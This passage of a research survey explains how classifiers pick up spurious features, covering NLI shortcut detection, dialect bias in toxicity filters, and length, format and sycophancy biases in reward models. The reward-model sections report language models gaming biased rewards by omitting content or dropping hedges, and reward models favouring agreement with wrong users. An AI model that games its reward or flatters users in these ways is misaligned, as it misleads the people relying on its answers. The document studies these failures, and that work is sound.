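A correlation between a biased feature and the label does not show whether the feature repeats other evidence. Halder, Hamman and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying Spuriousness of Biased Datasets Using Partial Information Decomposition*, split the information that two features give about a label into four parts:

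I(y; x^g, x^b) = unique to x^g + unique to x^b + shared + joint

Shared information is available from either feature, and joint information only from both together. The definition starts from the unique part. Consider every distribution Q that keeps the relation between x^g and y and the relation between x^b and y, but may change how the two features go together. Then

unique to x^b = min over Q of I_Q(y; x^b|x^g)

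The shared part is I(y; x^b) minus this minimum, and the joint part is the rest of the total. The table gives the results in bits for three of the earlier examples. In both corpora, the negation word is x^b and the antonym is x^g.

| Example | Unique to x^g | Unique to x^b | Shared | Joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Delicious" and the thumbs-up symbol | 0 | 0 | 0.091 | 0 |
| Corpus A | 0.055 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.075 |
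| Corpus B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In corpus A, the thumbs-up symbol and the negation word are equally correlated with the label, since each occurs in 40% of one class and 10% of the other. The decomposition distinguishes them because the symbol adds no information about the label beyond what "delicious" provides, while the negation word does add information beyond what the antonym provides.

It does not test conditional independence, however, since corpus A satisfies the assumption but has both shared and joint information. The zero for the corpus's negation word is surprising, because the word raises the odds of contradiction from 5:1 to 20:1 when an antonym is present. The zero arises because randomly marking 77.5% of the pairs that have an antonym and 2.5% of those that don't would reproduce the word's relation to the label. The definition therefore counts all the information the word carries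 about the label on its own as shared, and counts what the word adds to the antonym in the real corpus as joint.

Halder and colleagues propose measuring how spurious a dataset is by the information about the label that is unique to x^b. This is zero exactly when some random rule based on x^g could imitate x^b's statistical relationship to the label. They tested the measure on image datasets, including Waterbirds, in which waterbirds mostly appear on water and landbirds on land. Balancing the backgrounds reduced the information unique to the background from 0.167 to 0.0001 bits, and a network's accuracy on its worst combination of bird and background rose from 29.8% to 86.6%.

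The estimates are doubtful. On the balanced Waterbirds data, the four parts add up to only 0.035 bits, but a classifier with 86.6% accuracy on two equally common labels must have at least 0.43 bits of information about the label. The method first sorts the images into clusters, which probably discards most of the detail. On another balanced dataset, it found 0.246 bits unique to the background, where the true value should be near zero. Halder and colleagues acknowledge that small changes in the data can greatly affect the results and that the method needs the split into x^g and x^b in advance. The method measures information in the data, and the accuracies provide separate evidence about what the classifier relies on.

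### UNMASK: proposing and removing features

*UNMASK* starts without a list of biased features and ends with a measure of reliance. For MNLI, it uses 5,000 training pairs with equal numbers of each label:

- GPT-4o reads the pairs in batches of 40, without labels, and proposes surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false for any pair. This gave 625 candidates.
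- The system merges patterns with similar descriptions, which left 395. A second model, Qwen3-32B, checks whether the code matches the description, and GPT-4o repairs faulty code. After this step 301 remained, and merging patterns that occur in largely the same pairs left 172.
- Fisher's exact test, with a correction for the many comparisons, finds patterns that are associated with a label in 70% of the data. The association must also hold in the other 30%. The system groups patterns that tend to occur together, keeps the best of each group and selects the top ten.
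- For each pattern, the system looks at pairs that have the pattern but a different label from the one it suggests. A model that relies on the pattern should predict the suggested label too often there.
- GPT-4o then rewrites pairs to remove the pattern without changing the correct label. The code confirms the removal, and Qwen3-32B judges the label. The pattern counts as exploited if the probability of the suggested label falls by more than 3 points on average and a paired t-test finds the fall significant.

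The table shows the ten patterns. The odds ratio compares the odds of the label with and without the pattern, and "Coverage" is the share of that label's pairs that contain the pattern. The changes in probability are in percentage points and appear to be for BERT.

| Pattern | Label | Odds ratio | Coverage | Change | Exploited by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 3.5 | 88.5% | −15.0 | both |
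| Shared words over half the shorter sentence | Entailment | 3.2 | 38.7% | −13.2 | both |
| Shared words over 40% of all distinct words | Entailment | 3.1 | 26.2% | −11.4 | both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as premise | Neutral | 3.3 | 9.1% | −11.1 | both |
| Negation in hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | 31.6% | −7.9 | both |
| "Never", "none", "nothing" or "nowhere" in only one sentence | Contradiction | 5.6 | 6.4% | −8.6 | both |
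| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in premise, "no" or "none" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | 4.2% | −6.8 | BERT |
| "And", "but" or "however" in premise, "never" or "always" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 3.4 | 2.0% | −6.7 | BERT |
| Words like "all" or "never" in both sentences, negative in only one | Contradiction | 8.1 | 1.6% | −10.1 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in premise, "never", "none" or "no" in hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | 1.0% | −7.4 | neither |

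The pattern with the largest effect, more than two shared words, is weak evidence of entailment. It occurs in 88.5% of entailments but also in about 69% of other pairs, so it raises the probability of entailment only from 33% to 39%.

Some of the 15-point fall in the probability of entailment may be legitimate, because some edits may have changed the correct label. A person checked 50 of the edited MNLI pairs and found that the original label clearly still applied to 45. The other five were borderline, with changes such as "never" becoming "rarely". If a tenth of the edits turned entailments into neutral pairs and the model responded correctly, that alone could explain up to 10 points of the fall. The edits also remove other patterns in the same pair, so the paper treats each figure as an upper limit on that pattern's own effect.

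The fall of 7.4 points in the last row is nearly as large as the one for negation, but it was not statistically significant. The test used 27 edited pairs, compared with 421 for negation, and the paper estimates that a test of that size had only a 34% chance of detecting the effect. The paper still takes the result as evidence that a strong association in the data need not lead to reliance.

As a control, the system searched film reviews for patterns and found words such as "excellent" and "terrible". Its tests indicated that BERT exploited none of the 13 patterns it could test, with average changes below one point. However, an edit that removes "excellent" but keeps the review positive can replace it with another word of praise, so the result shows only that BERT does not depend on those particular words.

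The patterns can also serve as input to a bias-only model. With product training, BERT's accuracy on HANS rose from 52.4% to 63.8%, though it varied by about 4 points between runs.

*UNMASK* groups patterns that occur together without holding the label fixed, so it does not test conditional independence. Its code could support such a test because it gives a yes-or-no value for every pattern in every pair, and an analyst could shuffle these values within each label.

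### Sentence structure and subject area

Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the Wrong Lessons*, created a dependence between a text's subject area and its template (its sequence of parts of speech), then measured whether language models relied on that dependence. They call a template spuriously predictive in an area if it is much more common there than in the data overall. This definition describes dependence between the two features but does not hold the correct answer fixed.

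In one experiment, OLMo-2 models were fine-tuned on facts such as which country a city is in, with one template for each type of fact. The models were then tested with the usual template and with one from another area. The table shows how often the instruction-tuned model with 7 billion parameters answered correctly.

| Wording | Usual template | Template from another area |
|---|---|---|
| As in training | 0.92 | 0.51 |
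| Synonyms | 0.91 | 0.43 |
| Antonyms | 0.90 | 0.49 |
| Random words, same parts of speech | 0.22 | 0.27 |
| Paraphrase with different structure | 0.75 | 0.63 |

The model relied on the template, since its score fell by about 40 points when the template changed, even though the fact was the same. It also gave the trained answer when antonyms made the question senseless, as if it answered "France" to "Where is Paris undefined?" Its low scores for random words show that structure alone was not enough. Larger models were no more robust, and at 13 billion parameters the score fell from 0.94 to 0.40.

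The evidence for models that the team did not fine-tune is weaker. When judging the sentiment of tweets, GPT-4o scored 0.69 with synonyms for "in-domain" templates and 0.36 for "cross-domain" ones. But the team acknowledges that it does not know the closed models' training data, so it could not tell which templates GPT-4o had seen. Instead, it counted a template as in-domain for a given text if GPT-4o answered correctly with the original wording. A model that often fails with one wording will often fail with a close synonym too, so some difference would appear even if the model did not link structure to subject. The team also tested no reasoning models.

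### Balancing features by information gain

Sun, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Information Gain-Guided Causal Intervention for Autonomous Debiasing Large Language Models*, measure dependence between a biased feature and the label. They first fine-tune a language model on the original data and use an automatic method to identify biased features in it. They then require each feature to have zero information gain, meaning that knowing it does not reduce uncertainty about the label:

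H(y) − H(y|x^b) = 0

This holds exactly when p(y|x^b) = p(y). When the labels are equally common, each value of the feature must occur equally often with every label. If 300 of 1,000 negative reviews and 100 of 1,000 positive ones contain a negation, rewriting 200 reviews is enough to balance the feature. Linear programming finds the smallest number of changes, and the language model makes them. For example, it can add a negation to a positive review by replacing "remembering" with "cannot forget".

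The features can still be dependent given the label when information gain is zero. A positive review that says "cannot forget" contains both a negation and a verb whose meaning the negation reverses, as in corpus B. The factorisation would fail on such data, but the failure would be harmless, as it is in corpus B.

Fine-tuning Llama 3.1-8B on the rewritten data raised accuracy on HANS from 69.4% to 72.3% and on SNLI from 71.2% to 75.2%, while accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.3% to 83.8%. Gemma 2-9B also improved on HANS, from 65.5% to 67.0%, when trained on the data that Llama had rewritten. Balance may not be the only cause of these gains, since Llama's score also rose by 8 points on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions that was not among the training tasks. A comparison with the same amount of rewriting but no balancing would help separate the effect of balancing from that of rewriting.

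### Which of two correlated features a classifier learns

If two features always occur together in training, either one can explain the labels. Suppose every text in one class is Spanish code and every text in the other is English prose. Testing the classifier on Spanish prose and English code then shows which feature it has learned. When researchers ran this test on Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, it had learned to recognise the language. They tested 663 pairs drawn from 37 features.

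They gave each feature a strength s, similar to a chess rating. If D is the average log odds by which a classifier favours the first feature's answer over the second's on the conflicting texts, then

D ≈ s₁ − s₂

Feature strengths fitted to the other pairs predicted which feature would win in a new pair 92% of the time after fine-tuning, and 97% of the time for linear probes on the model's internal activations. Language was among the strongest features, while lying and sycophancy were among the weakest. Naming the intended feature in the prompt usually moved the fine-tuned model towards it but barely affected the probe.

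A single number per feature does not fully explain which feature a model learns. The fine-tuned model learned mood when confident texts were happy and hedged texts were sad, but it learned confidence when the researchers reversed the pairing. The researchers left most of the coding to AI and think it more likely than not that at least one of their conclusions is wrong.

Strength measures the classifier's reliance on a feature. A test of dependence would find none here, because both features are constant within each class, which makes them conditionally independent and means that shuffling changes nothing. Even so, product training could not help, because a bias-only model that recognised the language would be right on every example. The classifier needs examples in which the features disagree. When the researchers added one of the two missing combinations to the training data, labelled by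 the weaker feature, the classifier also classified the other correctly in 69% of cases.

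## Toxicity filters and reward models

A toxicity filter estimates whether a post is abusive, so that a website can hide it or send it to a moderator. A reward model scores an assistant's answers by how much people would like them, and developers train language models to write answers that score highly. Both classifiers learn from human judgements, and both pick up features that predict those judgements but are not what the developer wants to measure.

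### Identity terms, swear words and dialect

For a toxicity filter, x^g is whatever makes a post abusive, such as a threat or an insult. The best-known biased features are swear words, dialect, and identity terms such as "gay" or "Muslim". *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) reports that in HateXplain, a hate-speech dataset, 85% of the sentences with a neutral term for a minority are labeled "hate speech".

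Hartmann and colleagues sent over five million queries to five commercial moderation services in 2024. Google's service flagged 385 of 400 statements about Jewish people, though only half were toxic. The services also missed hate speech without obvious keywords. Perspective, a free service from a Google subsidiary, missed 21% of the hateful comments in a dataset of explicit abuse but 75% in one where the hatred is mostly implied. Two coders examined harmless sentences that the services had flagged. They attributed 15–27% of the errors at four services, and 6% at Perspective, to an identity term in an otherwise neutral sentence.

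Identity terms and swear words are partly necessary features. "Cheese is made by french people who smell", from a set of test sentences without swear words, insults a group only because it includes the word "french". Dialect is closer to a purely biased feature, since an inoffensive remark stays inoffensive in another dialect. Yet Perspective gave a toxicity score of 95% to "I saw his ass yesterday", which speakers of African American English understand as harmless, and 6% to "I saw him yesterday".

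*The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) examines two Twitter datasets, with about 25,000 and 100,000 tweets, and estimates each tweet's dialect from its vocabulary. African American English had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the first dataset and 0.35 with "abusive" in the second. A classifier trained on the first dataset wrongly labeled 46% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9% of those in white-aligned English. For a classifier trained on the second dataset, the corresponding error rates for "abusive" were 26% and 4.5%.

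Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, found the same pattern in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. Ghimire (2025), in *How AI Fails*, reports that the pattern persists in toxic-bert, a widely used open model that scores African American English as 1.8 times more toxic on average than standard American English.

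### Labels that depend on dialect

*Demoting Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (2020) separates two sources of this bias. The first is that a dataset may happen to contain more abuse in one dialect than in another, even if every label is correct. Researchers designed the factorisation for this ordinary case. The second is that annotators may judge the same content differently depending on the dialect.

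Sap and colleagues tested the second possibility by having three separate groups of workers rate the same 1,351 tweets, with five ratings per tweet in each group. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its estimated dialect, and a third was told to consider the author's likely race. For tweets in African American English, the first group answered "yes" 42.5% of the time when asked whether the tweet could offend anyone, compared with 33.1% for the second group and 30.1% for the third. Since the groups rated the same tweets, the labels depended on how the workers thought about dialect. Three quarters of the workers were white, and some may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced.

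Toxicity ratings also vary with annotators' beliefs. In *Annotators with Attitudes* (2021), annotators who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs were more likely to rate African American English as toxic and less likely to rate anti-Black language as toxic, according to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026). The study also found that Perspective's scores for anti-Black language were closer to the ratings of annotators who scored high on the scale.

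A hypothetical dataset of 1,000 tweets shows why the factorisation fails for such labels. A fifth of the tweets in each dialect are abusive, and annotators label all of these correctly, but they also label 40% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as toxic.

| Content and label | African American English | Other English |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive, labelled toxic | 100 | 100 |
| Inoffensive, labelled toxic | 160 | 0 |
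| Inoffensive, labelled non-toxic | 240 | 400 |

An inoffensive tweet has a probability of 0 of being toxic under the task's own rule, but a probability of 160/800 = 0.2 in the labels. The factorisation can at best recover p(y|x^g) for the training labels, which is 0.2. Collecting more labels in the same way would not change this. The stability premise fails because x^g's relation to the training label differs from its relation to the correct label.

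Conditional independence also fails. Among the tweets labelled toxic, all those in other English are abusive, but only 100 of the 260 in African American English are. As in the two-coin example, abuse and dialect both affect the label, so conditioning on the label makes them dependent. A model given only the dialect assigns African American English a toxic probability of 260/500 = 0.52. An inoffensive tweet in that dialect has a toxicity score of 0.40. Dividing by the dialect-only probabilities gives 0.4/0.52 = 0.77 for toxic and 0.6/0.48 = 1.25 for non-toxic, which rescale to 0.38 and 0.62. Product training therefore lowers the tweet's score only from 0.40 to 0.38, while an equally inoffensive tweet in other English scores 0. Including p(y) would lower the 0.38 to 0.26.

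### Debiasing compared with relabelling

Zhou, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Automated Debiasing for Toxic Language Detection*, compared debiasing with correcting the labels, using a RoBERTa-large classifier and 86,000 tweets from the larger of the two datasets. For debiasing, they trained the classifier with learned-mixin, pairing it with a simple model that saw only each tweet's estimated dialect. They also tried training on only the hardest-to-learn third of the data.

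The researchers had GPT-3 translate tweets labelled toxic from African American English into white-aligned English. If a classifier judged the translation non-toxic, they changed the original tweet's label to non-toxic. This changed 954 of 8,260 labels, and the researchers agreed with 84% of the changes in a sample of 50.

The last two columns of the table show how often each classifier flagged tweets by people who had reported their race.

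| Training | False positives, African American English | Flagged, white authors | Flagged, African American authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 16.84% | 7.24% | 12.61% |
| Learned-mixin against dialect | 16.07% | 7.50% | 12.55% |
| Hardest third of the data | 13.71% | 6.36% | 11.67% |
| Relabelled data | 12.69% | 6.93% | 10.60% |

Learned-mixin made little difference, and the crude relabelling did better than any debiasing method. Even after relabelling, the classifier flagged African American authors 1.5 times as often as white authors. The tweets in the last two columns have no toxicity labels, so the comparison assumes that both groups write toxic tweets equally often.

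The test labels have the same defect as the training labels. When a classifier flags a harmless tweet that annotators wrongly labelled toxic, the error does not count as a false positive, so the first column probably understates the problem. The small fall in the F1 score after relabelling, from 92.3 to 91.6, may also come partly from tweets that the classifier gets right but the test labels get wrong. Zhou and colleagues warn against using GPT-3's translations in practice, since its training data probably contained little African American English, and recommend recruiting speakers of the dialect as annotators.

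Debiasing had a larger effect on swear words. Using learned-mixin against a model that counted swear words reduced the false positive rate on tweets containing them from 64.7% to 43.7%, but overall accuracy fell from 94.2% to 89.7%. Swearing is evidence of abuse in many tweets, so a classifier that discounts it loses information. The false positive rate on tweets with neutral identity terms rose from 10.2% to 14.0%, which suggests that the classifier relied more on another shortcut, as in the experiments of Ravichander and colleagues.

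### How a reward model works

A reward model gives each answer a score r. Developers train it on pairs of answers to the same prompt, with a label for the one that people preferred. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, turns the two scores into a probability:

p(answer 1 preferred) = σ(r₁ − r₂), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

A reward model is therefore a binary classifier of answer pairs. Its x^g is the difference in quality between the two answers, and its x^b may be a difference in length, formatting or dialect.

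*Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 pairs from a standard benchmark, both in the original wording and in a rule-based translation into African American English. All 17 were less accurate on the translations, by an average of 4 percentage points, and the drop was statistically significant for 12. All 17 also gave the original answers higher scores than the translated ones. But when people had written both versions of a text, only six models scored the mainstream version higher. Some of the score gap in the first test may therefore be due to unnatural translations. However, the human-written texts had no prompt, which could also have affected the scores.

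### Product-of-experts training against length

Length is the best-known biased feature of reward models. In 2023, Shen, Zheng and colleagues, in *Loose lips sink ships*, applied product-of-experts training to it. For pairs of answers, the product takes a simple form. The order of the answers is arbitrary, so the two labels are equally common and p(y) cancels. If the main model's scores are m and the bias-only model's are b, multiplying their probabilities and renormalising gives

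σ((m₁ + b₁) − (m₂ + b₂))

The product treats the reward as the sum of a quality score and a length score. After training, developers keep only the quality score.

Shen and colleagues gave the bias-only model text with random noise added, rather than the length itself. The model had 560 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the main model, and they trained it with a higher learning rate. The noise obscures the meaning of the text, which makes length relatively easier to learn, but the small model may still learn other features.

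The correlation between reward and length fell in all three models, with the largest drop from 0.39 to 0.24 and the smallest from 0.26 to 0.24. The team then used the reward models to train assistants by reinforcement learning. For the assistant whose answers had grown most, answers were 15% shorter with the new reward model than with the ordinary one. Human judges gave the method a win rate of 57.5% against ordinary training, counting ties as half a win, though the team describes the number of samples as limited.

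### Why length and quality are dependent

A complete answer usually needs more words than an incomplete one. In *Explaining Length Bias in LLM-Based Preference Evaluations*, Hu, Song and colleagues (2024) divide an answer's quality into desirability, which includes correctness and consistency, and the amount of information, which tends to grow with length. With GPT-4 as the judge, detailed answers beat ordinary ones, and ordinary answers beat concise ones. But when they pasted the same answer three times, the tripled version lost to the original more often than it won, so the judge was evidently responding to more than the number of words.

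Suppose people prefer the more complete of two answers 80% of the time and do not care about length. The longer answer is the more complete one in 75% of pairs. People then prefer the longer answer in

0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.2 = 65%

of pairs, so a length-only model gives it a probability of 0.65. Completeness and length are dependent given the preference. Among pairs in which people prefer the first answer, it is the more complete one in 92% of cases if it is longer, but in only 57% if it is shorter.

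| The more complete answer is | True preference for it | After dividing out length |
|---|---|---|
| longer | 0.80 | 0.68 |
| shorter | 0.80 | 0.88 |

Division penalizes length, although the people in this example do not. If two answers are equally complete, the resulting reward model favors the shorter one with a probability of 0.65. A language model trained on this reward can therefore score higher by leaving things out.

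The correct adjustment would remove only the effect of length with completeness held fixed, which is zero here. Estimating that effect requires a measure of completeness, which the preference labels do not provide.

### Length and format in recent reward models

Some newer reward models have the opposite bias, against long answers. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem had a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length (171 words on average) and a wordier version of the correct answer (477 words). An older model based on DeBERTa chose correctly far more often when the correct answer was wordy. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, did worse with the wordy version and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer.

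Fein and colleagues corrected this by finding the average difference between the model's internal representations of wordy and concise correct answers, then deleting that direction from its representations. This reduced the bias in both kinds of model, while average accuracy on a general benchmark fell only from 70.1% to 69.3%. When each reward model picked the best of 64 answers to new mathematics problems, the correction raised the accuracy of the chosen answers from 62.1% to 62.8%.

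Other corrections reduce a bias on average but work less well in use. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (2024) adjusts scores after training, using only a batch of scored answers. In *Reward Bias Substitution*, Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026) applied that method's length correction to five reward models. With all prompts pooled, the average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But a reward model has to choose among answers to the same prompt, and within prompts the four newest models favoured shorter answers after the correction. For three of them, the within-prompt correlation was stronger than before.

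Lamparth and colleagues also trained a small Llama model by reinforcement learning, with and without a penalty on length. Their strongest penalty had these effects:

| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on open trivia questions | 56% | 41% |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |

Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change. The team's explanation is that reward models give higher scores to confident answers, so a model trained to be brief drops its hedges. They call this reward bias substitution, because the training pressure moves from one biased feature to another. The lower accuracy elsewhere could also have a simpler cause: a shorter answer leaves less room to work out the facts.

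They prove that no score computed on a fixed set of answers can reliably distinguish a successful correction from a substitution, even if the true quality of every answer is known. The same corrected reward model can help or harm, depending on which language model developers train with it. To tell the two apart, one has to train a model or select answers with the corrected reward, then measure the other biases in the resulting answers. None of the 30 published studies they surveyed reported enough to show that a correction had succeeded.

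Length is one of several surface features that developers now try to correct for. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) also counts paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold type, and measures word overlap, a known source of bias in MNLI.

### Causal methods

*Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* (2026) sorts causal remedies into those that weaken the influence of biased features and those that strengthen that of relevant ones. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) does both by adding training pairs. A language model rewrites an answer to make it better or worse in one relevant respect, such as accuracy, and the original and rewrite are labeled accordingly. Because the rewrite may also change the length, the method also pairs answers with a new question for which the relevant difference no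 longer matters, and labels these pairs as ties. Unlike division, these pairs provide evidence about what should happen when quality and length vary separately. Their value depends on whether the rewriting model changes only what it should.

Other methods constrain what the reward model learns. *Beyond Reward Hacking* (2025) adds a causal penalty to training, in a conditional and an unconditional version, and reports that both outperformed an ordinary reward model with a length penalty. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) trains separate causal and non-causal representations. On preferred answers to mathematics problems, its model's average reward hardly changed with length (the standard deviation between length groups was 0.03), while other reward models gave clearly higher rewards to shorter answers. This comparison resembles a test with the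 label held fixed, because it uses only preferred answers. Keeping the reward constant across lengths is reasonable if length doesn't matter among good solutions, but it would be a defect wherever longer answers are more complete.

### Agreement with the user

Reward models also favour answers that agree with the user. Fein and colleagues added a user's suggested answer to questions that each reward model could answer correctly without one. The table shows how often the model then preferred the user's answer.

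| Reward model | User is right | User is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa (older) | 60% | 63% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 84% | 43% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 89% | 31% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 96% | 24% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | nearly 100% | 58% |

An ideal model would always agree with users who are right and never with users who are wrong. Deleting a single direction had fixed the length bias, but it did not fix this one. It could not reduce agreement with wrong users without making something else worse, such as by reducing agreement with users who were right. If users are often right, agreement and correctness go together in the training data, and removing one can remove part of the other. The causal method with separate representations seems to work better. Adding a flattering prefix to answers lowered an ordinary reward model's accuracy by 11.4 percentage points on familiar data and 5.8 on unfamiliar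 data, but it lowered the causal model's accuracy much less.

Biases can also interact. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses by eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage sycophancy, although sycophancy did not change significantly in their training experiment.

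Sometimes the preference labels themselves favour agreement. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) had the language model Gemma compare answers using Anthropic's written principles for Claude, which discourage sycophancy. A reward model fitted to Gemma's choices, with a separate weight for each criterion, still gave sycophancy a positive weight. As with dialect, the training labels differed from the rule the developers wanted. To correct this, they required a weight of zero or less for every undesirable behaviour, so the labels determined only the size of each penalty.
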